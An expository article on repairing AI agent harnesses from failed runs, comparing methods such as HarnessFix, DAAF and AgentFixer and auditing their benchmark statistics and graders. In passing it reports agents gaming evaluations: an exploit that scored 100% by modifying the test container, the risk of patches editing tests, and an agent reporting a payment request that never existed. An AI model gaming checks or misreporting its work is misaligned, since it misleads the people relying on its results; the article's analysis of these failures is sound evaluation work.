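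Testing one step at a time also misses failures that need two repairs, such as when an agent refunds the wrong order and then uses a wrong delivery address. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest sets of messages whose correction makes a run succeed. In its controlled tests, correcting one message at a time found none of the failures that needed two corrections. Testing every pair would take many reruns, since a 60-step run has 1,770 pairs of steps. Li and colleagues skip most pairs by using a map of which messages depend on which. This cut the average number of reruns from 56 to 25 on 90 small artificial cases. When they hid 10% of the links in the map, the method found every minimal repair in 55% of cases, down from 100%.

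## Repairing prompts, tools and the surrounding software

An engineer who corrects step 3 of the refund run and resumes it gets that customer the right $54. The next customer who writes "the second one" may still get the wrong refund, because the order list and the prompt haven't changed. To prevent that, the engineer has to change the harness, which affects every later run, including the kinds that already worked. Suppose the engineer reverses the order list to put the oldest order first. "The second one" now works, but if the engineer leaves an instruction in the prompt to treat the first entry as the latest order, the agent picks the wrong order for a customer who asks about "my last order".

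Not every repair system tests whether a change breaks other tasks. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, which repairs workflows built on visual platforms such as Dify and n8n. FlowFixer edits the workflow itself, so the change lasts. But it accepts a patch once the workflow succeeds on the input that had failed, so it could accept one that breaks the workflow on other inputs.

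### What engineers can edit

The table pairs each editable part of a harness with a failure that editing it could fix. The travel example comes from FlowFixer. The limit of 50 tool calls comes from *Self-Harness* (2026), which describes agents that revise their own harnesses. The last row is the AppWorld run in which the agent never created its payment request, and the other rows use the refund shop.

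| Part | Failure | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A travel planner divides up a request for a summer trip to Iceland and loses the season and the hotel. | Tell the model to carry every constraint into the subtasks. |
| Worked examples | The agent skips the customer's confirmation, as one of its examples does. | Add the confirmation to the example. |
| Tool description or schema | The description of `list_orders` gives the wrong sort order. | Correct the description and return the dates. |
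| Error message | A tool answers "invalid request", and the agent repeats the same call. | Name the missing field in the message. |
| Memory and context | The harness trims the order dates to save space. | Keep dates when shortening tool results. |
| Control flow | The agent keeps calling tools without producing anything. | Interrupt it after 50 calls and redirect it. |
| Completion check | The agent reports a payment request that doesn't exist. | Let it finish only when the app's records show the request. |

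Some failures call for no edit. In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have a language model assign each failure to one of five causes in the harness or to "agent error", and they leave the harness unchanged for agent errors. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) gives a rule for recognizing such cases: if the tools work and the model has the information it needs, but every attempt fails on the substance of the task, the model probably lacks the knowledge. Because a single failure may also be bad luck, *Ecdysis* (2026) makes lasting changes only for failures that recur across tasks.

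### How HarnessFix works

Chen and colleagues built HarnessFix (June 2026) to turn failed runs into lasting repairs. They illustrate it with the same AppWorld payment run.

HarnessFix first converts the trace into a structured form. A language model labels each step with its role, its status and its effect on files or app data. The model then adds data links, which connect information to its source, and control links, which record why the harness moved from one step to the next. In the example, a data link runs from the payment tool's documentation, which lists the email address as required, to the request that omits it. A control link records that the harness let the agent finish because the previous step had the status "success", although nothing in the app had changed. The model also connects the steps to the prompts and lines of code that produced them.

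The diagnosis follows the links backward from the final failure to collect suspicious steps. A model then classifies each step by whether it created the error, passed it on or failed to catch it. The output lists the responsible steps, the root cause and the harness layers involved. For the payment run, those layers are loop control, verification and logging.

HarnessFix next merges diagnoses from different runs into one flaw record when they share a layer and a cause. An example of a flaw record is "completion accepted without any effect on the app".

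HarnessFix repairs a flaw by choosing from a fixed set of repair operators, such as validating arguments, limiting retries or requiring evidence before the agent can finish. It then writes a specification that lists the files the patch may change, the files it must not touch and the behavior it must produce. The patch for the payment flaw may change the agent's core code and the logging of results, and it must expose API errors and require evidence of an effect before the agent finishes. It may not touch the task data or the test labels, since a patch that edited the tests could raise the score without repairing anything.

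Finally, HarnessFix checks that the patch follows the specification and runs it on a separate validation set. It accepts the patch only if the target flaw becomes less common and the number of newly failing tasks stays within a limit. It records each rejected patch and the reason for rejecting it, so that it doesn't propose the same patch again in later rounds.

The operators come from the study of 30 open-source agent projects mentioned earlier, which found flaws in all seven layers of the harness. Flaws in loop control, tools and logging were the most common, and 29 of the 30 projects had them. Flaws in loop control were especially frequent in agents built for long tasks.

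### HarnessFix's results

Chen and colleagues divided the tasks of four benchmarks into sets for finding repairs, validating them and testing the final harness. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. They compared HarnessFix with four other automatic methods, two of which, GEPA and Meta-Harness, appear in the table. GEPA uses a language model to reflect on traces and rewrite the prompts. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to search for better harness code, drawing on earlier versions, their scores and their traces. The other two methods, SCOPE and ReCreate, scored lower than Meta-Harness on all four benchmarks. The agents and all the repair methods used GPT-5 mini.

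| Benchmark | Repair / validation / test tasks | Original harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 60 / 30 / 60 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 / 50 / 100 | 45.3% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 / 45 / 90 | 36.7% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34 / 17 / 34 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

HarnessFix gained 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points over the original harnesses on tasks it had not used for repair. Its lead over Meta-Harness is much less certain, since it amounts to three tasks on GAIA and one on Terminal-Bench. Chen and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison. The smallest, 0.00024, is 1/2¹², the chance of winning 12 out of 12 comparisons if each were an independent coin toss. Three runs on each of four benchmarks give 12 comparisons, but the runs reuse the same tasks, so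 the comparisons aren't independent.

To find out which parts of HarnessFix mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| Full HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |
| Prompt edits only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Without trace-grounded diagnosis | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
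| Without repair operators | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Without the regression test | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |

On GAIA, HarnessFix gained 7.8 points without its diagnosis stage and another 10.6 with it. The diagnosis helped little when the model could edit the harness freely, and the score was then only 50.6%. The version without diagnosis worked from summaries of the traces, so the 10.6 points are the advantage over summaries, not over complete traces. Meta-Harness read complete traces and came within 5 points of HarnessFix.

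Editing prompts alone raised scores on AppWorld by less than a point. Many of the failures there involved hidden API errors or agents that finished too early, and a better prompt can't reveal an error that the harness suppresses.

Chen and colleagues also checked the diagnoses against human labels for 80 failed test runs. HarnessFix identified the responsible step in 85% of the runs with the structured trace and 55% with the raw trace.

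The GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini also raised other models' scores, by 5.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.8 for DeepSeek V3.2, 8.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5 Plus. The same four models gained 14.5 to 17.7 points in the main experiment, where the harness was apparently repaired separately for each model, so a third to three fifths of the benefit carried over. This fits the earlier finding that the best repair depends on the model that carries out the run.

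### Regression tests

A regression is a task that succeeded before a repair and fails after it. Engineers have to test for regressions because even the model that writes an edit is bad at predicting them. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 revise a programming agent's harness over ten rounds and list, with each edit, the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. The model predicted 51% of the actual fixes, and 34% of its predicted fixes occurred, both about five times the rate for guessing. It predicted only 11% of the actual regressions, and 12% of its predicted regressions occurred, both about twice the rate for guessing.

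Harmful edits are common. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), agents rewrote their own skills (reusable instructions for a type of task), and 38% of a sample of 150 proposed updates did harm. The study also found that when inputs were reworded, the pass rate fell by 26.2 points on tests that required an exact match to a stored output, compared with 5.8 points on tests that checked whether the behavior met certain conditions. For the refund agent, a good test would check that A-1077 was refunded and A-1041 was unchanged, whatever the agent writes to the customer.

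Old mistakes can also get into the tests. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs as correct, the tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Letting the system retire outdated conditions reduced this to 8%, and it missed only slightly more regressions. If a shop stored the lamp refund as a correct result, its tests would reject the repair.

An agent can also fail a test by chance. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on each of 20 tasks it solved before. After an edit that has no effect on performance, the chance of at least one apparent regression is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A rule that allows no regressions would therefore reject most harmless edits. Engineers can account for this by rerunning the original harness as well and comparing the two failure rates. The test set also needs enough tasks that the original harness solves, because only those can reveal a regression. HarnessFix's validation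 set for Terminal-Bench had 17 tasks, and judging by its success rate, the original harness solved only about three of them.

### DAAF

HarnessFix writes new code and prompts, whereas *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) chooses among replacements that people have already written. It keeps a register of editable assets, each with a tested alternative. For the telecom help desk in τ²-bench, the register held five assets: the technical support procedure, the policy document, two prompts and a setting that allows several tool calls at once. DAAF reads a trace and chooses which asset, if any, to replace.

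It learns this from experiments. Let *R*(*S*) be the agent's chance of success on a task when the assets in the set *S* have been replaced. Put all the assets in a random order π, and let *P*(*c*) be the ones that come before asset *c*. The marginal effect of replacing *c* is

φ(*c*) = average over π of [ *R*(*P*(*c*) ∪ {*c*}) − *R*(*P*(*c*)) ]

This is a Shapley value, like the one that Causal Agent Replay uses to divide blame between steps. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 40% of the time with its original assets, 50% with a corrected tool description, 40% with a new prompt and 90% with both changes. The corrected description adds 10 points if it is applied first and 50 if it is applied second, so its marginal effect is the average, 30 points. The new prompt adds 0 points if applied first and 40 if second, so its marginal effect is 20. The two effects add up to the full gain of 50 points.

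Yuan and colleagues estimated these effects on 220 training tasks. For each task, they replaced the five assets one by one in two random orders and ran every stage twice, which took 5,280 runs. They then trained a small network to predict the effects from a trace, so DAAF doesn't have to try each replacement on a new failure.

The test used 114 other telecom tasks. The original agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, had failed 83 of them and solved 31. Yuan and colleagues also reran the unchanged agent as a control, which many repair studies omit.

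| What they changed | Failures recovered | Earlier successes that failed | Success on all 114 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | about 27% | 29% |
| Asset chosen by a language model | 36% | 19% | 48% |
| Asset chosen by DAAF | 63% | 3% | 72% |

The control shows that about 12 of DAAF's 63 points would have come from a rerun alone. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many earlier successes failed in the control, but the number can be worked out from their totals. About 33 of the 114 tasks succeeded and 10 of those were earlier failures, so about 23 of the 31 earlier successes succeeded again. The other 27% failed without any edit, so the 19% regression rate for the language model's choices is no evidence that its edits did harm.

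DAAF's 3% is so low that its edits must have made the agent more reliable even on tasks it had already solved. This may be because a single replacement was better for nearly every task. In the training runs, replacing only the support procedure changed the outcome in 52% of cases, while replacing any one of the other four assets did so in about 1%.

DAAF's scores also suggest that it rarely distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It chose a correct asset for 67 of the 83 failures, and its combined score for detection and choice was 68.02%. That score is twice the number of correct choices, divided by the sum of flagged runs and actual failures. Since 2 × 67 / (114 + 83) = 68.02%, DAAF must have flagged all 114 runs, including the 31 successes.

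Yuan and colleagues don't compare DAAF with a rule that always replaces the support procedure, so the 63% is good evidence that the new procedure works but weak evidence that DAAF can diagnose individual failures. Running the original system and each single replacement once on the training tasks would have taken 1,320 runs, a quarter of the number they used, and would probably have revealed the same improvement.

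### Edits that depend on each other

Testing one replacement at a time can miss useful combinations. In DAAF's training runs, a replacement changed the outcome in 11% of cases when it was the only replacement and in 31% when others were already in place. Part of that difference may be chance. An agent that almost always fails will probably fail again after any one edit, but once a better procedure has raised its success rate to about half, its results vary between runs even without another edit.

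The test tasks provide firmer evidence. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the agent's instruction prompt after applying DAAF's repair, the share of failures recovered rose from 63% to 82% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 11 to 27 points). The new prompt alone had almost never changed the outcome.

Edits can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues added each of the four parts of their final harness separately to the original harness. Adding memory raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.6 points, the tools raised it by 3.3, and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) raised it by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the original harness with only memory added scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3%. Lin and colleagues explain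 that several of the edits told the agent to recheck its work, and the repeated checks used up its turns.

An engineer should therefore test edits separately, then together. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the first two versions a coding agent wrote combined code fixes with a new prompt, and both did worse than the original. The agent flagged the shared prompt as a possible cause, tested the code changes without it, and later produced its best version by making a smaller addition.

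### When diagnosis is worth its cost

Chen and colleagues describe earlier methods as mainly trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. Meta-Harness fits this description only loosely, because its coding agent reads the traces to work out why a version failed. Lee and colleagues measured how much access to the traces helped on text classification tasks. The proposed harnesses had a median accuracy of 34.6% when the coding agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the raw traces. In the same setting, GEPA's median was 32.6%, slightly below the 34.0% for independent attempts with no search strategy. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) likewise found that detailed evidence of failures worked better than heavily shortened traces.

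These results support reading the traces, but they don't show that a separate diagnosis stage is necessary. The best evidence for such a stage is that HarnessFix scored 2.6 to 5 points higher than Meta-Harness, which used 64% to 101% more tokens for its repairs. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits for both systems, whereas Lee and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. A stronger model may need less help finding the cause in a raw trace, so the gap could be smaller with one.

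FlowFixer provides further support. It repaired 71.3% of 443 failed workflows, but only 47.0% when it worked from raw traces; GEPA repaired 58.8%. The paper also includes one of the few outside tests of AgentFixer, which located the responsible part of the workflow in 66.8% of cases, compared with 84.4% for FlowFixer. But the experiments had no control in which workflows were rerun without edits, and FlowFixer could try several patches until one worked, so some of its repairs may have succeeded by chance.

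Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no benefit from a repair loop that included root-cause reports. They tested Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and gave every method the same budget. Harnesses revised without access to the tests averaged 67.4%, slightly below the original 68.2%. Running the original agent five times and letting the model choose the best attempt reached 72.3%. On 34 tasks not used in the revisions, the original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

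Lin and colleagues measured their gain, from 69.7% to 77.0%, on the same 89 tasks they had used to make the revisions. On SWE-bench Verified, their final harness raised the success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although it used 12% fewer tokens. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that gains in another study, HarnessDev, also shrank or reversed on new tasks.

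HarnessFix gained 8.9 points on new Terminal-Bench tasks, but that is only three more tasks solved out of 34. It also started from a success rate of 17.6%, so there was more to repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that their agents' remaining failures came mostly from the models' limits, and that a simple command-line tool is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

Revising the harness brought large gains where the harness mattered more. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2 under the same two conditions. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive frames of the game. Each revision served a single game, so the results don't show that a repaired harness would help with other tasks.

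Repeated attempts are a fair comparison on a benchmark, but a business can't use them when every attempt takes effect, as when the shop issues a refund. Even where repetition is safe, it multiplies the cost of every request, whereas the shop pays for a repair's tokens only once. Diagnosis is therefore most likely to be worth its cost when the same failure recurs in many requests, the model is known to be capable of the task, and the shop has enough test cases to detect a regression. If there are only a few ready-made replacements, as there were for DAAF, it's simpler to test each one than to diagnose the failure.

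## What AgentFixer's benchmark gains show

IBM put AgentFixer's advice into practice by revising CUGA's prompts and running the agent on WebArena, where its scores rose. Mulian and colleagues conclude that repairs guided by recorded failures let smaller, cheaper models approach the accuracy of frontier models, and that they make agents more reliable in business use. A higher benchmark score supports a conclusion about production only if six premises hold:

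1. The gain is not chance.
2. The diagnosed repair caused it.
3. The metric measures what the developer claims to have improved.
4. The benchmark scores success correctly.
5. A higher average means more dependable behavior.
6. Production resembles the benchmark.

Suppose the refund shop rewrites a prompt, and its agent then solves 85 of 100 test requests instead of 80. The old prompt might also have scored 85 on a second run, or the model's provider may have updated the model in the same week. The score may count a request as solved if any of three attempts worked, although a customer gets only one. The answer key may accept refunds on the wrong order, the agent may have become erratic on a few kinds of request, or real customers may write messages unlike the ones in the test. If any of these is true, the higher score doesn't show that the new prompt serves customers better. AgentFixer's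 published results are detailed enough to check for the first three problems.

### The prompt repairs and their results

Mulian and colleagues edited four parts of CUGA's prompts:

- **Planner:** they tied the plan more closely to its schema, to reduce parsing errors.
- **Question answering (QA):** they added checks against omitted or invented information.
- **Action:** they based each step on the formal definitions of the available functions.
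- **Decomposition:** they added worked examples of how to divide a complex task, some general and some specific to the web.

The researchers also rewrote the examples that contradicted the guidelines and gave each variable the same name in every prompt. They then ran CUGA on 204 WebArena tasks that use GitLab, the benchmark's code-hosting site, where an agent might have to open an issue or count someone's code changes.

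The results use two measures, pass@3 and pass@avg. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The paper doesn't define pass@avg, but it is presumably the average success rate over the same attempts.

| Model | Prompts | Pass@3 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 47% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | Planner, QA and action edits | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | All four edits | 52% | 45% |
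| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 38% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Planner, QA and action edits | 42% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | All four edits | 46% | 35% |
| Mistral Medium | Original | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral Medium | All four edits | 42% | 34% |

With all four edits, the three models' pass@3 rose by 5 to 8 percentage points and their average success by 3 or 4.

### A paired test of the gains

Some tasks change their result between runs without any edit. If IBM's edits had no effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number of tasks that improved, *c* the number that regressed, and *n* = *b* + *c*. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

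*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, min(*b*, *c*))] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks out of *n*. This is the exact form of McNemar's test for paired results. It ignores the tasks that came out the same both times. For GPT-4o, 10 tasks improved and 1 regressed, so *p* = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ = 24/2,048, or about 0.01.

Mulian and colleagues published the counts in the table but no p-values. The last column is a calculation from their counts.

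| Model | Solved before and after | Improved | Regressed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Medium | 74 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.035 even after correcting for testing three models. The gains for Llama and Mistral, the models on which the paper's main claim rests, are not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

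The edits may still have helped these models, because a test this small can miss a real improvement. Four times as many tasks with the same proportions as Mistral's, 32 improved and 8 regressed, would give a p-value of about 0.0002. All three models also had more improvements than regressions, and their combined counts, 30 improvements and 7 regressions, again give a p-value of about 0.0002. This combined p-value exaggerates the evidence, because the three models attempted the same tasks and WebArena builds groups of similar tasks from templates. But it's reasonable to believe that the edits, or something else that changed between the runs, helped CUGA overall.

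*SKILL.nb* (2026) describes an agent that solved 53.7% of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. It beat the next-best method by 3.9 points, with a p-value of 0.029. With a quarter as many tasks, the same lead would have had a p-value of roughly 0.27. GPT-4o's gain of similar size is statistically significant even with only 204 tasks because so few of them went from solved to failed.

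Mistral's published counts don't match its percentages. The counts imply that it solved 76 tasks before the edits and 82 after, or 37% and 40%, but the reported pass@3 scores are 35% and 42%. The net gain is 6 tasks according to the counts and about 14 according to the percentages. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the percentages are right, the evidence that the edits helped Mistral is probably much stronger than the p-value of 0.11 suggests.

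For GPT-4o and Llama, the paired counts match the percentages to within a task or two, but they cover only the version with three edits, not the complete repair, which had the highest scores. With the complete repair, Llama's pass@3 rose by 8 points, a net gain of about 16 tasks. That gain would pass the test unless the results of more than about 50 tasks had changed, counting both gains and losses, so the complete repair may well have helped Llama. Publishing the results task by task would settle whether it did.

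### What the diagnosis contributed

A small p-value shows only that something changed between the two sets of runs. Rerunning the unedited version of CUGA in the same period, like the control in the DAAF study, would have ruled out changes in the models or the test websites as the cause. It is harder to show that AgentFixer's diagnosis, and not just careful editing, produced the gain.

AgentFixer's findings came from AppWorld, but IBM tested the repairs on WebArena, where CUGA works through a web browser. Mulian and colleagues describe the repairs as aimed at "similar failure patterns" and don't report running AgentFixer on WebArena's GitLab tasks before or after making them. Readers therefore can't check whether the flagged defects were present in the WebArena runs, whether the repairs removed them, or whether the newly solved tasks had previously failed because of them.

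The separation also makes it less likely that the engineers fitted their edits to the test tasks. A contradictory example or an inconsistent variable name could lower scores on any benchmark. The web-specific examples are an exception because they were written for web tasks.

The gains from the decomposition edit count against AgentFixer's diagnosis. On AppWorld, AgentFixer found few input or output problems in CUGA's Task Decomposition agent, unlike in most of the other agents, and it rarely found gaps in worked examples outside the two planning agents. Yet the decomposition edit, which added worked examples, was among the most useful. It accounted for 3 of the 4 points that GPT-4o gained in average success. For Llama, it added as much to pass@3 as the other three edits combined. The WebArena prompts may have had gaps that the AppWorld prompts didn't, and each edit's measured gain might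 have differed if the edits had been tested in another order. Still, if the flags had been a good guide to what needed repair, the planner edit would likely have helped more and the decomposition edit less.

AgentFixer tested the planner, QA and action edits only as a group, so their separate effects are unknown. It also didn't compare its results with those from prompts that an engineer had improved without the tool. That comparison matters because HarnessFix got a good part of its gain on GAIA without its diagnosis stage.

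Ordinary design work can produce large gains on WebArena. In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) compared 39 ways of presenting web pages and past actions to an agent running on Gemma-4-31B, with three runs on each of 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified. Adding plain-language notes on what had just changed on the page, such as a new button appearing, raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.3%. This 12.7-point gain is about three times the best average gain in IBM's experiment, though the model and set of tasks were different. The researchers found the improvement by testing design choices one after another, without a suite of failure detectors.

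IBM's before-and-after comparison is better controlled than most public WebArena reports, because it changed one thing at a time and kept the models and tasks the same. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, most of those reports describe complete systems that differ in their prompts, retry rules, search budgets and much else.

The experiment supports the claim that IBM's edits helped. It is plausible that engineers needed AgentFixer to find those edits, but the experiment didn't test this. IBM could test it by giving two groups of engineers the same failed runs and the same number of hours to revise the prompts, with only one group also getting AgentFixer's findings. Running both groups' prompts and the original prompts on new tasks would show how much the findings add.

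### Three attempts or one

According to the abstract of the AgentFixer paper, the mid-sized models' gains "substantially" narrowed the gap with frontier models, but that depends on the measure.

| GPT-4o's lead | Original prompts | All four edits |
|---|---|---|
| Over Llama, pass@3 | 9 points | 6 points |
| Over Llama, average success | 9 points | 10 points |
| Over Mistral, pass@3 | 12 points | 10 points |
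| Over Mistral, average success | 11 points | 11 points |

The gap between GPT-4o and the smaller models narrowed by 2 or 3 points on pass@3, but not on average success, where GPT-4o improved by as much as they did. The rise from 9 to 10 points isn't meaningful by itself because the percentages are rounded. With the first three edits, Llama was 8 points behind GPT-4o on both measures, slightly closer than before.

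A task solved once in three attempts counts fully towards pass@3 but only a third as much towards average success, so the two measures can rise by different amounts. Llama's pass@3 rose by 8 points. That alone would add at least 2.7 points to its average, because each newly solved task succeeded at least once. The average rose by only 3 points, so either most of the newly solved tasks succeeded only once, or Llama became less consistent on tasks it could already solve.

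Dividing average success by pass@3 gives the success rate per attempt on tasks that the agent solved at least once. With the complete repair, this rate fell from 84% to 76% for Llama and from 86% to 81% for Mistral, and stayed at about 87% for GPT-4o. Llama and Mistral can now solve more tasks, but they repeat their successes less reliably. A measure such as pass^3, which requires all three attempts to succeed, would measure this reliability directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

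IBM also cites low regression rates. After the edits, GPT-4o failed 1 of the 94 tasks it had previously solved, Llama failed 4 of 76, and Mistral failed 2 of 76. Mulian and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and it is a good sign, because edits to an agent often break something.

But these counts appear to be based on pass@3, which counts a task as regressed only if all three attempts fail. Suppose an edit cuts the agent's chance of success on a task from 90% to 45%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is still 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, so a serious loss would usually go unnoticed. Average success rose for every model, so these hidden losses can't have outweighed the gains, but they could still matter to the customers who send those requests.

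Cost is also a sensible argument for using Llama, the smaller model. With all four edits, Llama solves 46% of the tasks if it gets three attempts, and GPT-4o averages 45% with one. Llama is a real alternative if a company can tell which attempt worked and failed attempts do no harm. Repeated attempts could suit a task such as counting code changes, if the company can check the answer. They're a poor fit for opening an issue or paying a refund, where every attempt takes effect.

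The paper gives no figures for cost or speed, so it is unclear whether Llama would be cheaper. In the AppWorld runs, Llama made 939 model calls on the 24 tasks and solved 8, while GPT-4o made 590 calls and solved 14. That is about 117 calls per solved task for Llama and 42 for GPT-4o. A lower price per call could offset Llama's extra calls, but a company would have to compare the cost per solved task.

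Some companies can't choose between the models. Mulian and colleagues mention privacy as one reason to use smaller models, and a bank that can't send its data to an outside provider may have to run a model on its own servers. Such a company cares about the model's own success rate, not how far it is below GPT-4o's. An increase from 30% to 34% would help, although an agent that fails about two thirds of its tasks would still need close supervision.

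### WebArena scores in late 2026

GPT-4o was the frontier model in IBM's experiment, but newer agents score far higher on WebArena. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the GitLab results, because the newer agents ran on all 812 tasks.

Mulian and colleagues write that the revised prompts preserved CUGA's first place on WebArena. That ranking is based on a score of 61.7% on the full benchmark, which IBM reported in February 2025, before the repairs. Steel.dev, a website that tracks published scores, lists no higher result until September 2025. By the time the AgentFixer paper appeared in March 2026, six systems on the site had scored higher than CUGA, which now ranks seventh. WebTactix, which runs on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, leads with 74.3%. That score leaves out 13 tasks and would be 73.2% if they were counted as failures.

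Other teams have published scores that aren't among the tracker's top entries. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter web and phone agent, whose developers corrected wrong reference answers and errors in WebArena's grading scripts before testing several models. Oyamada and colleagues had three people check every automatic verdict on cotomi Act, their browser agent. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) gives WebArena-Verified results for three models that the NorthCUA team trained to operate computers.

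| System | Tasks and grading | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CUGA (2025) | Original WebArena | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Answers and scripts corrected by the Qwen-UI-Agent team | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 71.9% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | Same | 73.6% |
| NorthCUA-Pro | WebArena-Verified | 73.9% |
| WebTactix | Original WebArena, without 13 tasks | 74.3% |
| cotomi Act | Original WebArena, verdicts checked by people | 75.7% |

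Differences of a point or two in this table mean little because the systems had different graders and different kinds of help. For example, CUGA's prompts included hints about particular websites, while cotomi Act's only clarified the expected answer format.

People solved 78.2% of a 179-task subset in the original WebArena study. On the same subset, cotomi Act scored 80.4% and CUGA 64.3%. Cotomi Act solved four more tasks than people did, so it is fair to say that the best agents now do about as well as the people in that study.

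The Qwen-UI-Agent result is relevant to IBM's idea that smaller models can catch up. This 27-billion-parameter model matched Claude Opus 4.8, but did so through training. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-27B, which has a reported score of 41.5%. They had a language model examine each failed run, separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the task or the grader, and generate new training tasks aimed at the most common weaknesses. One recurring error they trained against was confusing the newest and oldest items in a list, the mistake that sent the refund to the wrong order. Failure diagnosis can therefore guide training as well as prompt edits, though the report's final score doesn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the training.

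Developers have also built harder tests. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a separate benchmark with a limit of 50 steps per task, the coding agents Codex (with GPT-6.1 Sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) share the top score of 62.3%. Another coding agent, OpenCode, scores 60.3% with Kimi 3.1 Pro.

CUGA's package page still lists its WebArena score as 61.7%, so it doesn't show what the repaired prompts would achieve on the full benchmark. CUGA has improved greatly on AppWorld. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, it now passes 93.5% of the standard test tasks and 92.8% of the harder ones. It passes all the tasks made from the same template for 91.1% of the standard templates and 84.2% of the harder ones. IBM has changed both the model and the harness since the AgentFixer study, and the page doesn't show how much of the rise came from repairs that AgentFixer recommended.

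## From benchmark scores to reliability in production

IBM's edits probably helped CUGA on WebArena. Whether a company's customers benefit from such a gain depends on whether the benchmark scores success correctly, whether a higher average score means more dependable behavior, and whether production resembles the benchmark.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the ability under test to solve a task, and whether the grader passes a run only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on the first point, and seven on the second.

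τ-bench's airline tasks had one of the plainest defects. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. It would score 38%, more than the 35% of an agent running on GPT-4o. A repair that made an agent give up sooner could therefore raise its score on these tasks while making it worse at its job.

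Programming benchmarks also pass faulty or incomplete code. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that SWE-bench Verified had passed 79 faulty patches because its software failed to read many of the test results. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to 106 tasks from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, and deleted one block of changes at a time. On 36 of the tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks.

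They also audited 82 graders from Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include data processing and statistics, and confirmed that 27 either accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One grader compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

Agents sometimes pass benchmarks by cheating. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

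Benchmarks also score some successful runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. People settled the verdict on 104 runs, and two language models agreed on the verdict for the other 46. The agent had succeeded in 16 runs and the task was broken in another 7, so 23 of the 150 failure scores (15.3%) were wrong.

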